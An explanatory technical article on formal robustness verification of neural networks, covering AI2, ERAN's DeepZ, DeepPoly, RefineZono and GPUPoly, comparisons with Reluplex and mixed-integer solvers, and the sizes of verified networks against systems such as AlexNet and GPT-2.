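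Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For a perturbation bound δ, every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value from its original one up to 1, independently of the others. All other pixels stay fixed. For example, if δ is 0.2 and an image has three pixels with values 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, the first can't change, but the other two may each rise to as much as 1. Gehr and colleagues used six bounds from 0.001 to 0.085, which gives 60 properties per dataset.

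Each convolutional network had four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers. Gehr and colleagues give a size of 53,000 neurons, which must refer to the CIFAR-10 network, since the layer sizes they list add up to only about 13,800 for the MNIST network. AI2 took at most 1.5 minutes for each MNIST property and at most an hour for each CIFAR-10 property.

On the MNIST network, AI2 proved 80% of the properties with zonotopes for both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, but none with boxes for any bound of 0.025 or more. The difference was smaller on the CIFAR-10 network, where AI2 proved the same properties with boxes as with zonotopes for the two largest bounds. For both networks, AI2 proved every property for δ = 0.001 and at least one for δ = 0.085.

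The shapes mattered even more on a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. Boxes proved 11 of its 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same size, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes proved 35. Keeping 64 zonotopes proved more properties of the MNIST network at each of the four largest bounds. The paper gives the new total as 45, but at least one more property at each of four bounds would make it at least 47. All these runs finished within an hour.

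The smallest bound, δ = 0.001, inflates these counts. Both datasets store each brightness as one of 256 levels, so the brightest value below 1 is about 0.996. Under this bound, only pixels at 1 qualify for brightening, and 1 is already the maximum. If the images kept their original levels, each of the ten sets for this bound contains a single image, and running the network once proves the property. On the nine-layer MNIST network, boxes would then have proved only one of the 50 properties in which any pixel could change, and zonotopes 33.

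Anderson and colleagues later ran a similar brightening test with their own version of AI2 because they had no access to the original. With 64 zonotopes, AI2 exceeded their limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time on every property of their convolutional network. Gehr and colleagues had reported only boxes and single zonotopes for networks of this kind, so the two results are compatible, but the more precise 64-zonotope setting was evidently too slow for convolutional networks.

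Verifiers that push sets through a network now work on parts of language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small, more understandable networks that researchers train to imitate part of a language model. For sets of similar sentences, they proved limits on how far such an imitation can differ from the original. They had to analyse each layer separately because the verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model.

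### Why brightening is a narrow test

MNIST images show white digits on a black background, so most pixels are too dark to qualify for brightening. In one of the paper's examples, an image of an 8 with δ = 0.085, 84 of the 784 pixels may change, and each can only get brighter, by at most 0.085.

The more common robustness test lets every pixel value rise or fall by at most a perturbation bound ε. With ε = 0.085, the resulting set of images contains all the brightened versions of the 8, so a proof for this set would also cover brightening. Most of the set consists of images in which the other 700 pixels have changed too, and a proof for brightening does not cover those. The larger set is also harder to analyse, because its input zonotope has 784 noise terms instead of 84 and it usually leaves more ReLUs unstable.

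The brightening test was still harder than the earlier test that inspired it, which brightened all the pixels together. In the newer test, pixels change independently, so it can represent a shadow that covers only part of an image. AI2 could also represent the more common test exactly, with a single zonotope. When Singh and colleagues ran that test on a network with 610 neurons, AI2 was slower and proved fewer properties than their own tool, DeepZ, which has a faster ReLU rule.

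### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare training methods that are supposed to protect a network from attacks. The attack in question, the fast gradient sign method, calculates a noise pattern that is likely to mislead the network and adds it to the image, multiplied by a small number ε. They trained the MNIST convolutional network in four ways:

- Original: ordinary training, with no defence.
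- GSS: training with a penalty based on this attack.
- Ensemble: similar training that also uses attacks on other networks.
- MMSTV: training on images altered by a stronger version of the attack that takes several steps.

For each of 20 random images, they repeatedly halved an interval to approximate the largest δ for which AI2 could prove the label unchanged for every ε from 0 to δ.

| Training | Average verified bound |
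|---|---|
| Original | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

The MMSTV network had the largest verified bound for all 20 images, and its average bound was eight times that of the undefended network. On one image of a 0, the attack with ε = 0.3 made the undefended network classify it as a 9. AI2 proved that the attack fails against the MMSTV network on the same image for every ε up to 0.3.

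These proofs cover very few images. The altered versions of a picture form a straight line from the original, so a zonotope needs only one noise term to describe them. If an attacker chose a slightly different noise pattern, the resulting image would be off that line and the proof would not apply to it.

The verified bounds also depend on how well AI2 can analyse each network. A bound of 0.026 is the largest that AI2 could prove, but the network may resist the attack at much larger values. MMSTV may have made the network more robust, easier to analyse, or both. In a short summary of their work, Gehr and colleagues described the result as a difference in how "amenable" the networks are to verification with AI2. Measuring the difference in robustness would require the exact bounds, which AI2 cannot calculate.

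## What did ERAN add with DeepZ, DeepPoly and refinement?

ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, is a collection of analyses with public code from the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) at ETH Zurich, which also developed AI2. It replaced AI2's slow treatment of the ReLU with faster rules and added exact solvers for cases where those rules are too imprecise. The SRI Lab says that ERAN subsumes AI2 and recommends that researchers compare their tools with ERAN instead of AI2.

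Its main analyses are:

- DeepZ (2018), which uses zonotopes as AI2 does, but with a new rule for the ReLU.
- DeepPoly (2019), which gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound.
- RefineZono (2019), which tightens DeepZ's bounds with linear programs and exact solvers.
- RefinePoly (2019), which does the same for DeepPoly and adds constraints that cover several ReLUs together.
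- GPUPoly (2020), which runs DeepPoly on graphics processors.

DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly are incomplete. When a robustness proof fails, ERAN searches for a misclassified image, so, unlike AI2, it can sometimes return a counterexample.

### DeepZ's rule for an unstable ReLU

At an unstable ReLU, DeepZ computes a new formula for the ReLU's output and leaves the rest of the zonotope unchanged. It doesn't split the zonotope, so it avoids AI2's slow and imprecise joins.

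Let x be the ReLU's input, with bounds l below 0 and u above 0. DeepZ writes the output y as a multiple of x, plus a constant, plus a new noise term ε between −1 and 1:

y = λx + μ + με

On a graph of y against x, this formula covers a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u, a lower side y = λx, and an upper side y = λx + 2μ. Singh and colleagues looked for the parallelogram with the smallest area that contains the ReLU's bent line.

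The lower side is valid for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper side must not pass below either end of the bent line, (l, 0) or (u, u). This requires

2μ ≥ −λl

2μ ≥ (1 − λ)u

The height of the parallelogram, 2μ, is therefore the larger of these two limits. As λ increases, the first limit rises and the second falls, so the height is smallest where they are equal:

λ = u/(u − l)

μ = −lu/(2(u − l))

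Multiplying the height by the width, u − l, gives an area of −lu. This is exactly twice the area of Planet's triangle relaxation.

For l = −1 and u = 3, the rule gives

y = 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375ε

with an area of 3. A slope of 0.5 would give an area of 6, and a slope of 1 would give 4. The parallelogram also contains negative outputs, which no ReLU can produce. At x = −1, for example, y can be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.

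Applying the rule takes time proportional to the number of noise terms. DeepZ can process the neurons in a layer in parallel because their formulas don't depend on each other. But each unstable ReLU adds a noise term, and a larger perturbation bound makes more ReLUs unstable, so DeepZ slows down as the bound grows.

DeepZ's rule isn't tighter than AI2's in every case. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, AI2 proved that y₂ is at least y₁. The input of the first ReLU there is 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which lies between −2 and 2. DeepZ would use a slope of 0.5 and get

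y₁ = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ − 0.25ε₃ + 0.5ε₄

If y₂ were 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃, y₂ − y₁ could be as low as −0.5, so the proof would fail. But DeepZ did better than AI2 on the 610-neuron network from the previous section.

DeepZ also handles two smooth activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, by enclosing their S-shaped curves in parallelograms. The slope of each parallelogram's slanted sides is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. All of DeepZ's calculations allow for rounding errors.

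### DeepPoly's rule

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) started from Planet's triangle instead. DeepPoly keeps the triangle's upper side, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), and only one of the two lower sides, whichever gives the smaller area:

- Keeping y ≥ 0 gives an area of u(u − l)/2.
- Keeping y ≥ x gives an area of −l(u − l)/2.

For a ReLU y = max(0, x) with x between l = −1 and u = 3, the relaxation has area 6 with the lower bound y ≥ 0 and area 2 with y ≥ x, so DeepPoly keeps y ≥ x. It keeps y ≥ 0 when u is at most −l.

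| Rule | Area for l = −1, u = 3 | Outputs allowed at x = −1 | Outputs allowed at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's triangle | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | 2 | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| DeepZ | 3 | −0.75 to 0 | 2.25 to 3 |

DeepPoly's shape has a smaller area than DeepZ's but does not lie inside it. DeepPoly is more precise at x = 3 and DeepZ at x = −1, so either may prove a property the other can't.

DeepPoly drops one of each ReLU's two lower bounds to keep the number of bound combinations from growing exponentially. To bound a later neuron, it replaces each earlier neuron in a sum with that neuron's own bound. If the sum contained ten ReLUs with two lower bounds each, there would be 2¹⁰ ways to combine them, compared with one way when each ReLU has a single lower bound.

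### Substituting bounds backwards

DeepPoly continues the replacement layer by layer until only the network's inputs are left. For an upper bound, it replaces neurons that have positive coefficients with their upper bounds, and those that have negative coefficients with their lower bounds. For a lower bound, it does the opposite.

Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

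h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

h₄ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

y₁ = h₃ + h₄ + 1

y₂ = h₄

The property to prove is that y₁ is always greater than y₂.

The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so the first two ReLUs are unstable. The two possible lower sides give equal areas here, and DeepPoly chooses 0:

0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1

0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1

DeepPoly now needs bounds on h₁ + h₂. Since h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2, simple ranges give an upper limit of 4. Adding the two linear upper bounds instead gives

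h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2

because x₂ cancels. Since x₁ is at most 1, the limit is 3. The true maximum is 2, so substitution removes half of the error. The lower bound is 0, which means that the third ReLU is always active and h₃ equals h₁ + h₂.

Separate ranges for the two outputs can't settle the property. DeepPoly finds that y₁ lies between 1 and 5.5 and y₂ between 0 and 2, and these ranges overlap. It therefore applies the same substitution to the difference:

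y₁ − y₂ = h₃ + 1 = h₁ + h₂ + 1 ≥ 1

The unstable neuron h₄ cancels, which proves the property.

### Results on image classifiers

Singh and colleagues tested both tools on the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the common robustness test, in which every pixel may change by up to ε, instead of AI2's brightening test. The table shows the results for the largest networks.

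| Dataset | Neurons | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | DeepZ's average time | DeepPoly's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 48,064 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | 48,064 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | 48,064 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | – | 29 s | – |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
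| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

(Both papers give the first network's size as 34,688 neurons, but the layers listed in the DeepZ paper add up to 48,064, which is also the figure in the SRI Lab's later list.)

DeepZ proved 97% of the properties on the 88,500-neuron network, but only 50% on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, even though ε was much smaller there (0.006 instead of 0.1). An ε of 0.1 lets each pixel change by about 25 brightness levels, and an ε of 0.006 by about one and a half.

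All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. The normally trained networks tested were much smaller. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 neurons, DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties at ε = 0.01 and DeepZ proved 46%. On another with 4,106 neurons, DeepPoly proved 79% and DeepZ 58%. DeepPoly was also up to four times faster on these two networks.

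DeepPoly and DeepZ differed most on a network with 3,010 tanh neurons, trained on adversarial images. At ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties, while DeepZ proved only 1%.

DeepPoly was slower than DeepZ on all the convolutional networks, because DeepZ was better at skipping the many zero coefficients in their layers.

Other researchers built tools that use different methods but are as precise as DeepZ and DeepPoly. On fully connected ReLU networks, DeepZ proves the same properties as Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, and was up to 2.5 times faster in the experiments. DeepPoly is as precise as CROWN.

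### Rotated digits

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove that a 610-neuron network still recognises a digit after rotation. They took one MNIST image of a 3, let each pixel change by up to 0.001, and then allowed any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees.

Rotating an image moves its pixels to positions between the original ones, so each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones. DeepPoly can't take the set of all rotated images directly as input, so Singh and colleagues calculated a range of values for each pixel that covers every angle in an interval, and gave DeepPoly the resulting box.

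A box for the full 110 degrees contains far too many images that are not rotations of the 3. The angles were therefore divided into 220 half-degree intervals, and DeepPoly was run separately on each. The pixel ranges were still too wide unless each interval was itself divided into 300 parts, whose ranges were then combined into one box.

| Boxes given to DeepPoly | Angle parts per box | Time | Proved? |
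|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 5 min 52 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 7 min 59 s | yes |

According to Singh and colleagues, this was the first robustness proof for rotations of this kind. It covers a single image on a small network. The method works because a rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so its whole range can be divided into small pieces. Dividing the range of each of an image's 784 pixels in the same way would produce far too many boxes to check.

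### RefineZono and exact solvers

DeepZ's errors build up because it calculates each layer's bounds from the imprecise bounds of the layer before. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented RefineZono, which calculates tighter bounds for some neurons in selected layers.

In early layers, RefineZono uses a mixed-integer linear program, the exact 0-or-1 encoding described in the section on Planet. Solving this program becomes very slow as the number of layers grows, so in later layers RefineZono uses ordinary linear programs with Planet's triangles.

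The solver has a time limit for each neuron. If it runs out of time, it still returns a correct bound, though not the tightest one. RefineZono then continues the zonotope analysis with the new bounds. These may show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, in which case the ReLU adds no error. Otherwise, the new bounds give a smaller parallelogram to approximate the ReLU.

In the paper's example, DeepZ finds that the input of one ReLU lies between −1.5 and 1. The exact solver raises the lower bound to −1, which reduces the area of the parallelogram from 1.5 to 1. After further refinement at the last layer, the lower bound on the correct label's score rises from 1.65 to 3.25, and the upper bound on the other label's score falls from 3.6 to 3. The correct label therefore always scores higher, which DeepZ alone could not prove.

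Refining every neuron would take too long, so RefineZono ranks them. It prioritizes neurons with wide ranges or large outgoing weights, since errors in those affect the next layer most. Singh and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing it on one network. The running time hardly changed, but RefineZono failed to verify two images that it had verified with the original ranking.

That network was the 9×200 network, an ordinary MNIST classifier with nine layers and 1,810 neurons. The results for ε = 0.015 were:

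| Tool | Properties proved | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 12% | 3.7 s |
| DeepPoly | 30% | 0.9 s |
| RefineZono | 38% | 826 s |

RefineZono proved 8 percentage points more of the images robust than DeepPoly did, but took about 900 times as long. It was still much faster than an earlier, purely exact verifier based on mixed-integer programs, which did not finish within several days on images that RefineZono proved robust in 14 minutes.

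The SRI Lab later improved on this result with PRIMA, which adds constraints on small groups of ReLUs. According to the lab's figures for the same network and ε, PRIMA proved 624 of 950 correctly classified images robust, or 66%, in an average of 395 seconds. At most 911 of the 950 could have been robust, so 287 remained undecided.

RefineZono was sometimes faster on a larger network. It averaged 193 seconds on the 48,064-neuron MNIST network at ε = 0.2, but 748 seconds on an ordinary convolutional network with 3,604 neurons at ε = 0.12. The larger network had been trained with DiffAI, so RefineZono had few neurons to refine.

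### Complete verification of small networks

RefineZono is complete if the exact solver has no time limit. RefineZono first tries to prove the property with DeepZ. If that fails, it encodes the whole network and the property as a mixed-integer program, using DeepZ's bounds to tighten the encoding.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a small three-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.03. They compared three ways of calculating the initial bounds, all of which led to proofs for 85% of the images. The average time was 123 seconds with simple ranges, 35 seconds with linear programs and 28 seconds with DeepZ. Simple ranges were quick to calculate but left the exact solver with a harder problem. Linear programs gave tighter bounds than DeepZ but took longer to calculate.

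They also checked property 9 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which had taken Reluplex 28 hours. They divided the input region into 6,300 smaller regions and proved the property for all of them in 227 seconds, more than four times faster than the best previous tool. Dividing the region is practical here because the network has only five inputs.

The SRI Lab lists an average time of 9 seconds for ERAN's later complete mode on property 9. It lists 83 seconds for property 7, which Reluplex could not finish.

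### GPUPoly

DeepPoly was far too slow for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took about 41 hours to analyse one image on an 18-layer residual network, in which some values skip layers and rejoin later.

Most of this time goes into backward substitution, which DeepPoly repeats for the neurons in every layer, each time going back to the input. For n layers of N neurons, the number of steps grows in proportion to n²N³. Doubling the width of every layer therefore makes the analysis eight times slower, and doubling the number of layers makes it four times slower.

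Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, noted that each substitution is a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. GPUPoly calculates the same bounds as DeepPoly, with two further savings:

- It stores only the coefficients that can differ from 0. For a neuron in a convolutional layer, these form a small block in each earlier layer. In the paper's example, the block has 18 neurons one layer back and 32 neurons two layers back.
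- It stops substituting for a neuron once the ReLU's phase is certain, because DeepPoly then handles that ReLU exactly and tighter bounds would not help.

On the networks where Müller and colleagues could run both, GPUPoly was several hundred to 68,000 times faster than DeepPoly. The next table shows some of GPUPoly's results on residual networks for the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. PGD trains the network on attacked images without aiming to make it verifiable.

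| Layers | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| 18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| 18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 0.017 s |
| 34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 0.035 s |

The largest network had 967,000 neurons, about 11 times as many as the largest in the DeepZ and DeepPoly experiments. It classified only 356 of the 1,000 test images correctly. GPUPoly proved robustness for 229 of those, or 23% of all the images tested.

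The very short times also depend on training with DiffAI, which leaves few unstable ReLUs, so GPUPoly can usually stop substituting early. For a small number of images, early stopping fails and the analysis takes far longer, which the median does not reflect.

The PGD networks were much more accurate, but GPUPoly needed minutes rather than milliseconds for the 18-layer one, and ε was much smaller. An ε of 1/500 is about half the step between two neighbouring brightness levels. If the altered images had to use the standard 256 levels, the set being verified would contain only the original image.

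### Is ERAN still maintained?

ERAN no longer seems to be under active development in 2026, although the SRI Lab does not appear to have announced its end. As of April 2024, the newest paper in the lab's documentation was the PRIMA paper from 2022, and the installation instructions still specified a 2021 version of the commercial solver Gurobi.

*Verifier Backends*, a list kept by the developers of Vehicle, a language for writing neural network specifications, labelled Reluplex as unmaintained in April 2023. The list did not label ERAN as unmaintained, but it notes that ERAN has no automatic testing of code changes.

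The group's next verifier was MN-BaB, described in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. It combines PRIMA's constraints with case splits and runs on graphics processors. For each part of the problem, it calculates a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds another label's. If the bound is negative, it splits that part in two and calculates a bound for each half. It has proved the property once the bounds for all parts are positive. SRI Lab's *MN-BaB* code is adapted from the group's entry in the 2022 verification competition.

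The SRI Lab's recent work is mostly on other subjects. In July 2026, the projects at the top of its public code page included AI agents for the proof language Lean, benchmarks for AI-written code and attacks on compressed models, but no neural network verifiers.

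## How large were the verified networks beside the deep learning systems in use?

The networks in these experiments range from 300 neurons to almost a million. These sizes alone don't show which tool could handle the largest networks, because each tool's developers chose their own networks and properties. A few researchers ran several tools on the same problems.

### AI2 against Reluplex

Gehr and colleagues ran AI2 and Reluplex on seven fully connected MNIST classifiers. The smallest had three layers of 20 neurons, and the largest had nine layers of 200. For each network they used the 60 brightening properties described in the section on AI2, with a one-hour limit per property. They left out convolutional networks because Reluplex did not support them.

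On networks with up to 600 neurons, Reluplex typically finished within a few minutes, and the two tools proved about the same number of properties. AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex crashed on some. The results were very different for the two largest networks:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Proved by AI2 (64 zonotopes) | Proved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×200 | 1,200 | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
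| 9×200 | 1,800 | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

AI2 took at most a few minutes on average. Gehr and colleagues also gave Reluplex unlimited time to check properties that AI2 had already proved for the large networks, and it often ran for more than 24 hours.

These properties were probably easier to prove than Reluplex's score of zero would suggest. AI2 proved 11 of the 60 on the same network using only boxes, which track a separate range for each neuron. Reluplex can calculate similar ranges when it tightens its bounds, so it should have been able to prove at least some of those 11. Crashes like those on the smaller networks may partly explain why it proved none.

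Reluplex disproved some properties of the 9×200 network and returned counterexamples. Since AI2 is sound, these properties must be among the 15 that it left unproved.

### Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer solvers

Bunel and colleagues compared complete verifiers in 2017, giving each tool one processor core, 20 GB of memory and two hours per query. They tested Reluplex, Planet, several verifiers of their own, and Gurobi on the mixed-integer encoding with bounds from Planet's relaxation.

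Reluplex settled 149 of the 188 ACAS Xu queries, beating both Planet and the mixed-integer solver. BaBSB, the best of the new verifiers, settled 185 within one hour and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. BaBSB divides the input region in two, instead of splitting ReLUs, and calculates new bounds for each half. To choose which of the five inputs to divide, it quickly estimates how much each choice would improve the bounds.

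Three years later, Bunel and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger convolutional MNIST classifiers, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, both trained to be robust. They checked local robustness for perturbation bounds between 0.11 and 0.175.

The first properties selected were the simple ones, meaning those that the mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds. With the same time limit, Reluplex and Planet timed out on all of them. BaBSB, the best tool on ACAS Xu, settled only some, because dividing the input region works poorly with 784 inputs.

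This test favoured the mixed-integer solver, since properties were classed as simple based on that solver's own successes. The time limit was also very short for Planet, which solves two linear programs per neuron before its search begins. For 1,226 ReLUs, that is 2,452 programs, which would take about seven minutes at the 0.17 seconds per program that Bunel and colleagues measured on this network. Reluplex and Planet also relied on the free solver GLPK, while most of the other tools used Gurobi, which may be faster.

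Only ERAN's complete mode and BaBSR, another new verifier, roughly matched or beat the mixed-integer solver. Bunel and colleagues ran these three on all 2,200 properties with a limit of one hour. BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and uses a quick estimate to choose which to split next, settled the most properties on both networks. ERAN did better than the mixed-integer solver on the larger network and worse on the smaller one.

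The tools' ranking changed again on a set of small artificial networks with strongly correlated neurons. The mixed-integer solver was the best, and BaBSB was among the worst. A tool's rank therefore depended on the kind of network as much as on the network's size.

Later comparisons usually leave out the first verifiers. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) treats Marabou as the replacement for Reluplex, BaBSB (by Bunel and colleagues) for Planet, and MN-BaB for ERAN. König ran the three replacements and five other complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, with 100 images per classifier. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

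The next table covers the ReLU networks without max-pooling, with 2,500 properties for each dataset. Every pixel could change by up to 0.012, or about three brightness levels. A property counts as settled if at least one tool in the group settled it.

| Dataset | Tools | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | five on ordinary processors | 1,744 | 169 | 587 |
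| MNIST | three on graphics processors | 2,180 | 128 | 192 |
| CIFAR-10 | five on ordinary processors | 26 | 946 | 1,528 |
| CIFAR-10 | three on graphics processors | 102 | 2,262 | 136 |

The tools that ran on graphics processors settled about 92% of the MNIST properties and 95% of the CIFAR-10 properties. Most of the MNIST results were proofs, but almost all of the CIFAR-10 results were counterexamples. A tool can therefore settle a high share of properties even if it proves very few networks robust.

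König also found that the best tools often solved different problems. Of the 1,913 MNIST properties that at least one of the five CPU tools settled, all five settled only 42.

### The largest network for each tool

The table below gives the largest network from each tool's own early experiments, as described in the previous sections.

| Tool | Network | Neurons | Inputs | Property | Time | Result |
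|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex (2017) | ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | ten properties covering ranges of flight conditions | about 10 days in total | 130 of 171 proved, 36 disproved |
| Planet (2017) | simplified LeNet, MNIST | 1,357 | 784 | a 3 is never labelled as a 4 if pixels change by up to 8% | 1 min 47 s | proved for the one image tested |
| AI2 (2018) | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 53,000 | 3,072 | brightening, δ from 0.001 to 0.085 | up to 1 hour each | all 10 proved at the smallest δ, at least 1 of 10 at the largest |
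| DeepZ (2018) | convolutional, MNIST | 88,500 | 784 | local robustness, ε = 0.1 | 133 s on average | 97% proved |
| DeepPoly (2019) | the same | 88,500 | 784 | the same | 400 s on average | 97% proved |
| GPUPoly (2020) | 34-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 967,000 | 3,072 | local robustness, ε = 8/255 | median 0.035 s | 229 of 1,000 images proved |

From Reluplex to GPUPoly, the number of neurons in the verified networks grew more than 3,000-fold in three years, but the two tools did different jobs. Reluplex checked whole ranges of flight conditions that engineers had described in advance, and it could disprove properties as well as prove them. GPUPoly checked small neighbourhoods of individual images and could prove properties but not disprove them. The largest network it checked was also inaccurate and had been trained to make verification easier.

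The neuron counts aren't fully comparable either, because only 66 of the 1,357 neurons in Planet's network have phases.

### The deep learning systems of the time

AlexNet is a convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its designers, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reported that it had 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters, which are the weights and biases learned during training. ResNet-50, which He and colleagues introduced in 2015, classifies the same photographs and has 50 layers. The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for translating text, has 213 million parameters in its larger version. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters.

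An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. This gives 13,305 parameters:

- 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases in the first hidden layer, or 300 in total.
- 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases in each of the next five layers, or 12,750 in total.
- 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases in the output layer, or 255 in total.

The following table compares the larger systems with it. The neuron count for ResNet-50 is the number of ReLUs implied by its layer sizes.

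| System | Parameters | Compared with ACAS Xu | Neurons | Compared with ACAS Xu | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | 4,500 times | 650,000 | 2,200 times | 150,528 pixel values |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 26 million | 1,900 times | 9 million | 30,000 times | 150,528 pixel values |
| Transformer, larger version (2017) | 213 million | 16,000 times | depends on the text | – | a sentence |
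| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 113,000 times | depends on the text | – | up to 1,024 tokens |

A transformer has no fixed number of neurons because it repeats the same calculations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The larger Transformer of 2017 has 4,096 ReLUs per token in each of the six layers that process the input sentence. For a sentence of 25 tokens, that is about 614,000 ReLUs, nearly the number of neurons in AlexNet, and the layers that produce the translation add more.

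AlexNet, which was five years old when Reluplex and Planet appeared, had 12 times as many neurons as AI2's largest network and seven times as many as the largest network in the DeepZ and DeepPoly experiments. In 2020, GPUPoly's largest network had about one and a half times as many neurons as AlexNet. But the GPUPoly network's input images had only 3,072 pixel values, about a fiftieth of AlexNet's input size, and it sorted them into 10 classes instead of 1,000.

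### Why neurons and parameters give different answers

An ACAS Xu network has 44 parameters per neuron and AlexNet has 92, so the size ratio between them is about twice as large in parameters as in neurons.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a separate weight for each neuron in the previous layer. Doubling the width of all the layers therefore doubles the number of neurons but quadruples the number of weights between them. If an ACAS Xu network had 100 neurons per layer instead of 50, it would have 600 neurons and 51,605 parameters, almost four times as many parameters as before.

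AlexNet's last three layers are fully connected. They contain 9,192 neurons, just over 1% of the total, but about 58.6 million weights, nearly all of the network's parameters.

Convolutional layers have the opposite effect because neurons for different parts of the image share their weights. The first layer of AI2's CIFAR-10 network has 21,600 neurons but only 672 parameters. The whole network has 53,000 neurons and about 113,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes that Gehr and colleagues list. Their 9×200 MNIST network has 1,800 hidden neurons and about 480,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 network therefore has about 30 times as many neurons as the MNIST network but less than a quarter as many parameters.

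AlexNet has 12 times as many neurons as AI2's largest network and about 530 times as many parameters. ResNet-50, which is almost entirely convolutional, has fewer than half as many parameters as AlexNet but about 14 times as many neurons.

The number of neurons usually matters more than the number of parameters for a verifier that searches through ReLU phases, because each unstable ReLU may need a case split. The number of parameters affects how long each calculation takes and how much memory it needs. Neither number measures how hard a particular problem is.

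### Why the property and the inputs matter

All the early tools failed on some very small networks. Bunel and colleagues trained a set of networks to decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. The basic version had 10 inputs and 100 hidden neurons in four layers of 25. The largest had 400 hidden neurons. The tools had to determine whether any input could make the score for "odd" exceed the score for "even" by a chosen margin.

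No tool settled more than half of the 27 queries within two hours each. In contrast, DeepZ proved local robustness for most images on a network with 88,500 neurons in about two minutes each. The smaller networks were harder to verify because the queries were not limited to the neighbourhood of one image. The tools also settled a query much faster when the true answer was far from the chosen margin than when it was close.

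The number of inputs can be as important as the size of the network. One benchmark in the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, more than AlexNet, but each has only two inputs and one output. These networks combine simple linear functions, and their designer stacked several separate calculations into one fully connected network so that more tools could read it. As a result, many of the weights are zero, and the parameter count mostly reflects the file format.

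Another benchmark uses image generators with up to 68 million parameters. A generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle, and a second network uses the picture to estimate how far away the vehicle is. Since only the five numbers vary, a verifier can divide their ranges into small pieces, as BaBSB does for ACAS Xu.

### The largest networks in 2025 and 2026

The competition is the best indication of what verifiers can handle today. Researchers propose benchmarks, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists networks with as few as 100 parameters and as many as 138 million. The next table shows a selection.

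| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
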